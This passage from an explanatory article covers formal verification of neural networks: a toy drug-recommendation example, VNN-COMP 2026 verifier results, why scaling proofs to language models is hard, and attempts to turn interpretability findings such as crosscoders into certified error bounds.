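The proof also covers only the range the engineers asked about. For a patient with a creatinine level of 6, a is 4, b is 0 and the score is 4, so the network recommends drug A to someone whose kidneys are probably failing. If the engineers had asked about every level from 2 to 6, a verifier could have found this counterexample.

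### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers on the same tasks. Each task has a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Second place went to a program that a university team had built in two months with Claude's help. These tasks give an idea of the range:

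| What the network does | Number of weights | What the verifiers tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated small drone | 275 | The drone stays stable |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Its advice has certain properties for whole ranges of flight conditions |
| Recognizes objects in small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel very slightly doesn't change the answer |
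| Recognizes objects in photographs | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly doesn't change the answer |

The 94 per cent covers only tasks that people chose for comparing tools, so it isn't the share of all such questions that verifiers can answer. For example, they removed some tasks that were too easy. The largest network accounted for only 18 tasks, and some of those involved changing a single pixel. The transformers had two or three layers and recognized only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly even when the pictures were unaltered. The sentence classifier works on lists of numbers that another language model makes from the sentences, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

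Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 85 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 60 per cent of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel would alter the answer. For another 14 per cent, it couldn't decide within 1,000 seconds. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified only 58 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove 35 per cent safe.

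The verifiers can be wrong too. The organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. They eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check, the way Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

Frontier language models are far larger than these networks. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than two million times as many as the transformers there. Text adds a further difficulty because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. If a model uses 100,000 different words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts that are just ten words or fragments long. Proofs about all of them are practical only if the texts follow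 a pattern that a verifier can handle as a whole.

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would need a specification of what to check. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255" can be written as a range of numbers, but nobody knows how to write "a request for dangerous medical advice" that way.

Researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies which words a model weights most when it processes a text. Its method can turn a finding about one input into a certified statement about every input that differs from it within set limits.

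Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a replacement network can differ from GPT-2 when someone rewords a sentence. By training the replacement for this test, they reduced the limit for one layer by about 90 per cent. But they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20. They also had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

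### Turning an explanation into a proof

People can always prove how accurate a network is on a fixed set of examples by running it on every one and recording each calculation. This proof is exact but long, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. Understanding the network should make a shorter proof possible. For the creatinine network, someone could check thousands of levels between 2 and 4 one at a time, or notice that c cancels out in (c − 2) + (4 − c), so the score is always 2.

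*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how researchers have used this idea since 2024 to measure understanding. Gross and colleagues started with toy transformers. Others later studied networks trained on an algebra problem, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. But people had to write each proof by hand.

The paper shows how to produce such proofs from a *crosscoder*, a kind of replacement network that uses one set of features for all layers. The proof has to limit how far the replacement can drift from the original. At each layer, it uses

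error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 and every layer added an error of 0.1, the limit would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and more than 100 after ten. A limit that large guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy.

This is roughly what happened with a model of 33 million weights that writes children's stories, where the method gave informative limits for some individual layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because the proof treats features one at a time, even when several affect the same neuron. In the standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total effect at an average neuron. The researchers raised this to 60 per cent by penalizing such overlaps during training, with almost no loss of accuracy in the replacement, but the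 errors were still too large for a useful proof about the whole model.
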